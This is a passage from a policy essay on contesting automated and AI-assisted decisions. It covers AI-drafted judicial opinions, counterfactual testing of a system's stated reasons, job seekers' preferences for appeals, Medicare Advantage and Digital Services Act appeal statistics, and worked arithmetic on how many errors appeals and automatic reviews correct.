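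That last claim fits a tool that turns survey answers into a risk score better than it fits a language model, which can apply a rule to the facts in a file and cite the page. The demand for a human author is harder to dismiss, but it depends on what counts as writing. Judges and arbitrators have long signed text that assistants drafted, as Dario Milo did for an arbitrator in 1999. A judge who checks an AI draft against the evidence, corrects its errors and can answer questions about the rest can defend it without having written most of it, but a judge who signs it unread cannot. If the law demands thoughtfulness, as Waldron argues, the time the judge spends on the draft matters more than who drafted it.

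The argument has become more practical as more judges use AI to write. *Against AI-Shaming v2*, an essay by the American law professor Lawrence Lessig published in December 2026, discusses the rise of AI-written opinions. Shaming judges for using AI may encourage them to hide it, which would make it harder to find out how they worked. Courts could instead ask judges to disclose whether a model drafted the reasons and whether the judge had reached a view before reading them. That would reveal more than a general statement that the judge remains responsible.

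### Testing a reason before sending it

An agency can check a system's stated reasons by changing a file and running the claim again, the same method that can show whether the system is open to argument. If the stated reason is missing medical evidence but the system still refuses the claim after the agency adds a sample doctor's letter, that reason was at best incomplete. If the result changes when the agency alters a detail that the refusal does not mention, such as the claimant's address, the refusal left out a reason.

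At 4 seconds a run, five such runs for each of the 2,160 daily refusals would take 12 hours of computing, or six hours with two copies of the system running. Changing one detail at a time could miss a factor that matters only in combination with others, and officers would have to choose which details to test.

The test would be useful even when it confirmed the reason. If adding a doctor's letter turned the refusal into an approval, the agency would know before sending a decision that the claimant might be entitled to the money. It could then ask her for the letter and delay the ruling until she had time to reply.

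## Do appeal rights restore legitimacy?

An appeal can correct a mistake or let a person object to a correct decision. Suppose an agency refuses a man benefits because his income is ten dollars over the limit. If the figure is accurate, his appeal will fail, but he can still make the agency show him the calculation, argue that the limit treats people with irregular work unfairly, and get an answer. Without an appeal, he has only the agency's word. A woman wrongly refused benefits also needs an answer, but above all she needs the money in time to pay her rent.

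Computer scientists separate contesting a decision from what they call recourse. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), a person seeking recourse accepts that the decision was correct and wants to know how to get a better one, while a person contesting it thinks it was wrong. The claimant whose doctor's letter is missing falls between the two, because the refusal fits her file but not her health. Contesting a decision gets harder when an official makes it with a machine's advice. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), the claimant then also has to understand how the official used the advice.

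### Job seekers who want an appeal anyway

If people wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should want them most from systems that make many errors. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this prediction by asking 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between two AI hiring systems. They randomly varied who made the decision, the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (about 10%, 20% or 30%), and which safeguards it offered. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that a job seeker chose a system.

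| Feature of the system | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A person decides with AI advice, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| 10% wrongful rejections instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A person decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

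The appeal, a human re-review, did not become more attractive as errors became more common. Its average gain was 15.6 points. If its value had been proportional to the risk of a wrongful rejection, the gain would have been about 8 points at the lowest error rate and 23 at the highest. Wang and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 3 points in either direction.

They conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, which fits the 1990 experiment in which students thought a procedure fairer when they could speak, even if they spoke too late to change anything. But the result has other explanations. Applicants may doubt that an employer with a poor system would handle appeals any better. They may also want a second chance whether or not the rejection was wrong, and a second chance is worth about the same to them at every error rate. That would be self-interest,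 not concern for standing. Or they may have counted the good features on the screen without working out how one affects another.

The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeal was free. Participants read only that re-review was available, not how long it took or how often it succeeded, so an appeal that never changed a result could have produced the same 15.6-point effect. The German letters had the same weakness, since a reason with almost no content raised fairness ratings.

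The loan experiment and the surveys by Martin and Waldman also found that a chance to object helps. But acceptance is hard to infer from behavior. On five-point scales, the job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. Because they need work or money, people apply to employers whose methods they doubt and claim benefits from agencies they distrust.

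### Who should look again, and how soon

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues had participants, as would-be borrowers, choose between review processes that differed in who carried out the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a prompt answer. According to Wang and colleagues, the type of review and its speed mattered more to participants than the reviewer's identity. So people who might resent an instant refusal still want a quick answer when they challenge it.

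A follow-up study by Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, helps explain why people prefer a human reviewer. It starts from the idea that people want control over the process to improve their chances, and think a human reviewer is easier to influence than software. In the online study, participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. Participants also valued interacting with the reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood.

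This is a problem for the view that human review is only a matter of dignity. A reviewer whom people can influence may respond to a good argument, but may also be swayed by charm or a sympathetic story, as the judges who favored the repentant defendant were. An agency could preserve the openness to good arguments by letting appellants talk to a reviewer and requiring the reviewer to say which fact or argument changed the result.

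### What a right to contest contains

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should have an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modeled on due process. American proposals at the time mostly focused on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments, and Kaminski and Urban wanted this right in addition. The hiring experiment gives their argument some support, since the option to appeal increased a system's attractiveness to applicants more than twice as much as an audit did.

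Rights to contest a decision can differ in two ways. A law can set out detailed steps or state a general standard, and it can regulate only the procedure or also define what counts as a wrong decision. American credit card law has detailed rules on both procedure and errors. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a billing error, and the law lists what counts as one. The card company must settle the dispute within 90 days at most, and may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. If it breaks these rules, it can lose up to $50 even if the bill was right. The GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but specifies almost nothing about how to do so.

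A vague right to appeal lets the organization whose decision is in dispute design the appeal process. In an article from the University of Melbourne, Kaminski questions whether a company whose interests differ from its users' will provide adequate process and fair results. According to the same article, submissions to the Australian government raised the questions of who should be able to contest a decision, what they could contest and how a review should run. In *Designing for Contestation* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller look for answers in administrative law, which has long governed challenges to officials' decisions. Abiri calls for notices in plain language, easy filing, help for the people affected, and an impartial review by a known date.

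### One denial in nine

American health insurance has some of the best figures on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the federal insurance for older and some disabled people. They often require prior authorization, which means the insurer must approve a treatment in advance. KFF, a health research organization, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

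That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so about 9% of all denials changed. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials. Nobody knows how many of those were wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If even a quarter were wrong, insurers left more than twice as many wrong denials in place as they reversed.

A reversal doesn't always mean the insurer misjudged the request. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document, as happened to the woman with the missing doctor's letter. In such cases the appeal serves the same purpose as a response window, but later and with more paperwork.

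Figures for 2025 cover only the largest insurers, which denied 12% of standard Medicare Advantage requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). These figures are not directly comparable with those for 2024, so the lower reversal rate is not evidence that first decisions improved. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so it is unclear whether appeals overturned many denials or only a few.

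In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Insurers in two other public programs, Medicaid managed care and the federal insurance marketplace, face no automatic outside review, and they reversed only 47% and 43% of appealed denials. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers review appeals more carefully when they know an outsider will see them next. The programs differ in their patients and rules, so this is only one possible explanation.

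### Complaints to platforms

Online platforms handle far more appeals than insurers do. Under the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), users can challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. Article 20, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, gives them at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The platform must reverse an unjustified decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which must be made "not solely on the basis of automated means."

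Users have contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms can apparently use machines to remove posts quickly and still give users a way to get them restored. But reversal rates vary too much between companies to serve as a common measure of error. In the second half of 2025, YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of the complaints it decided, and the shopping site SHEIN did so in 93.5%, according to Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which uses the platforms' own reports.

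Those platforms decided 45.3 million complaints in six months. Spending one minute on each would take about 730 full-time staff, and spending five minutes would take about 3,600. Large companies can afford that. But Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions without setting a minimum time per complaint, so reviewers could approve decisions in seconds. The ban also covers complaints that users win. A better rule might let software restore posts immediately and require human review only before the platform rejects a complaint.

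In October 2025 the Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Such an appeal gives users no voice, although it may still catch some errors. The findings suggest that the Commission wants more than a complaint form, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

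Users who lose a complaint can go to an independent dispute body, usually at the platform's expense, but few do. Kieran Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

That last figure overstates how often the platforms were wrong. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that one dispute body, User Rights, decided 66% of its cases about restricted content on the ground that platforms had not supplied the information it needed. Nearly all of those rulings favored the user. Another body, Appeals Centre Europe, ruled for the user in 59% of the roughly 3,000 cases where it could see the content. Eder and colleagues have an interest in the system, since they work for User Rights and for a company that sells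 moderation services.

Platforms don't have to obey these rulings. The final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation almost 90% of the time at TikTok but only about 13% of the time at Meta's platforms. A user can therefore win a ruling with written reasons, which gives her some standing to object, and still not get her post back.

### A million decisions

Appeals correct few errors when few people use them, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system decides 1,000,000 cases and its only errors are 30,000 wrongful refusals (3%). If 10% of the people wrongly refused appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 2,400 errors and leave 27,600. In the table, only the share who appeal changes.

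| Share of wronged people who appeal | Errors repaired | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,200 | 28,800 |
| 10% | 2,400 | 27,600 |
| 25% | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| 50% | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| 100% | 24,000 | 6,000 |

Better reviewers can't correct errors that no one appeals. If reviewers got every appeal right but only 10% of the people wronged appealed, they would correct 3,000 errors, just 600 more. Halving the system's error rate to 1.5% would do far more, leaving 13,800 errors uncorrected with no change to appeals. To get the same result only by raising the appeal rate, the agency would need more than two-thirds of the people it wronged to appeal.

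The people who appeal are not a random sample either. The man who overturned Cigna's refusal to pay for his vitamin D test was a physician. An agency that relies on appeals to fix its mistakes will fix more of them for people who know the rules, have the time or can find a lawyer. Two claimants wrongly refused for the same reason may get different results because one is better at filling in forms.

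### Seconds to refuse, months to appeal

Automation usually speeds up the first decision and leaves appeals to people. Medicare Advantage insurers took a median of about one day to answer a standard request in 2025, but they have 30 days to decide an ordinary appeal about care. The woman refused disability benefits in 4 seconds could wait 265 days for a hearing. The refusal takes effect at once, so she goes without benefits while she waits, and the agency saves money.

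A fast system can also lengthen the queue for corrections, as Robodebt did. If 10% of the 2,160 people the agency refuses each day appealed, and each appeal took two hours, the agency would need 54 officers to keep up. If it had only 40, the wait for an officer would grow to more than four months within a year.

Suspending a decision during an appeal shifts the burden of delay to the side that controls how long the appeal takes. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped someone's welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for one. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let officials stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. Americans whose disability benefits end on medical grounds can still keep receiving them during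 an appeal if they ask within 10 days of the notice, but they may have to repay the money if they lose. In Germany, an objection generally suspends an official decision automatically, with exceptions such as tax demands.

Suspending a decision during an appeal is risky for appellants who must repay the money if they lose. At $1,000 a month, someone who lost after nine months could owe $9,000, while someone who lost after one month would owe at most $1,000. An agency that had to keep paying during appeals would have a reason to decide them quickly, which would also reduce its losses to people who appealed only to prolong their payments.

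Suspending a refusal doesn't help a new claimant, who had no payments to continue, so she needs an interim payment. Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for older and disabled people with little money, can pay some severely disabled applicants for up to six months before officials decide their claims. Applicants don't have to repay the money if officials later find that they are not disabled. An agency could make similar payments to appellants if a quick check shows that their claims are plausible.

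Deadlines for reviewers work only if missing one has a consequence. A Medicare Advantage insurer that runs out of time on an appeal must send the case to the independent reviewer. European dispute bodies also put pressure on uncooperative platforms by issuing default rulings, but these rulings don't decide whether the user's post broke the rules. The short deadline should bind the reviewer, not the appellant. Britain's Detained Fast Track hurried both, and appellants could not gather their evidence.

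Automatic review of refusals reaches the people who would never appeal. In the million-case example, suppose the system refuses 300,000 people, 30,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of each group, rightly and wrongly refused, appeal and each appeal takes two hours, officers spend 60,000 hours. If they catch 80% of the errors they see, they correct 2,400. Spending 15 minutes on every refusal instead would take 75,000 hours. At the same 80% rate, officers would correct 24,000 errors, ten times as many for a quarter more work. A 15-minute review probably catches fewer errors than a two-hour appeal with new evidence, but even at 40% officers would correct 12,000. People should still be able to appeal afterward.

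The last remedy is to pay people who never appealed. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,400 successful appeals were won because the system had misread the same rule. The agency could correct the error and run all million cases again. At 4 seconds per case, 50 copies of the system would finish in less than a day. The agency could then pay everyone the mistake had affected. Michigan eventually reversed most of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, so the lack of an appeal is poor evidence that a decision was right.

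### Do easy appeals give back the time saved?

An agency might object that easy appeals would cancel the benefit of a fast system. Linna and Linna (2025) make the related point in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that AI could speed up court proceedings, or slow them down if people have to check its work and correct its errors.

The objection holds if enough people appeal. Officers would need 250,000 hours to spend 15 minutes on each of the million cases. If the system decided the cases instead, and half of the 300,000 people it refused appealed, the appeals would take 300,000 hours at two hours each, which is more time than the system saved. The agency would break even if about 42% of the people refused appealed.

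However, people appealed against officers' decisions too, so only the additional appeals reduce the time the system saves. Many appeals also don't need two hours. If half of the 150,000 appellants only had to send a missing document, the system could decide their claims again. If it approved them all, officers would spend 150,000 hours on the remaining appeals, and the agency would still save 100,000. Asking for missing documents before refusing anyone would save more time. The 150,000 appellants would also include 15,000 people the system had wronged, of whom 12,000 would win. Correcting those errors is part of deciding claims, and an agency that doesn't do it saves time only by leaving the people it wronged to bear the consequences.

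Some people will abuse an easy appeal. The Digital Services Act lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from users who often file manifestly unfounded ones. According to Kieran Maynard, platforms did this about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, including 1.5 million times on YouTube. The figures don't show how many of the suspended users also had valid complaints. A benefits agency should be slower to suspend anyone's right to appeal, because a claimant can't take her case to another agency. It could reply briefly to a repeated appeal that contains nothing new, and have an officer spend two hours on any that does.
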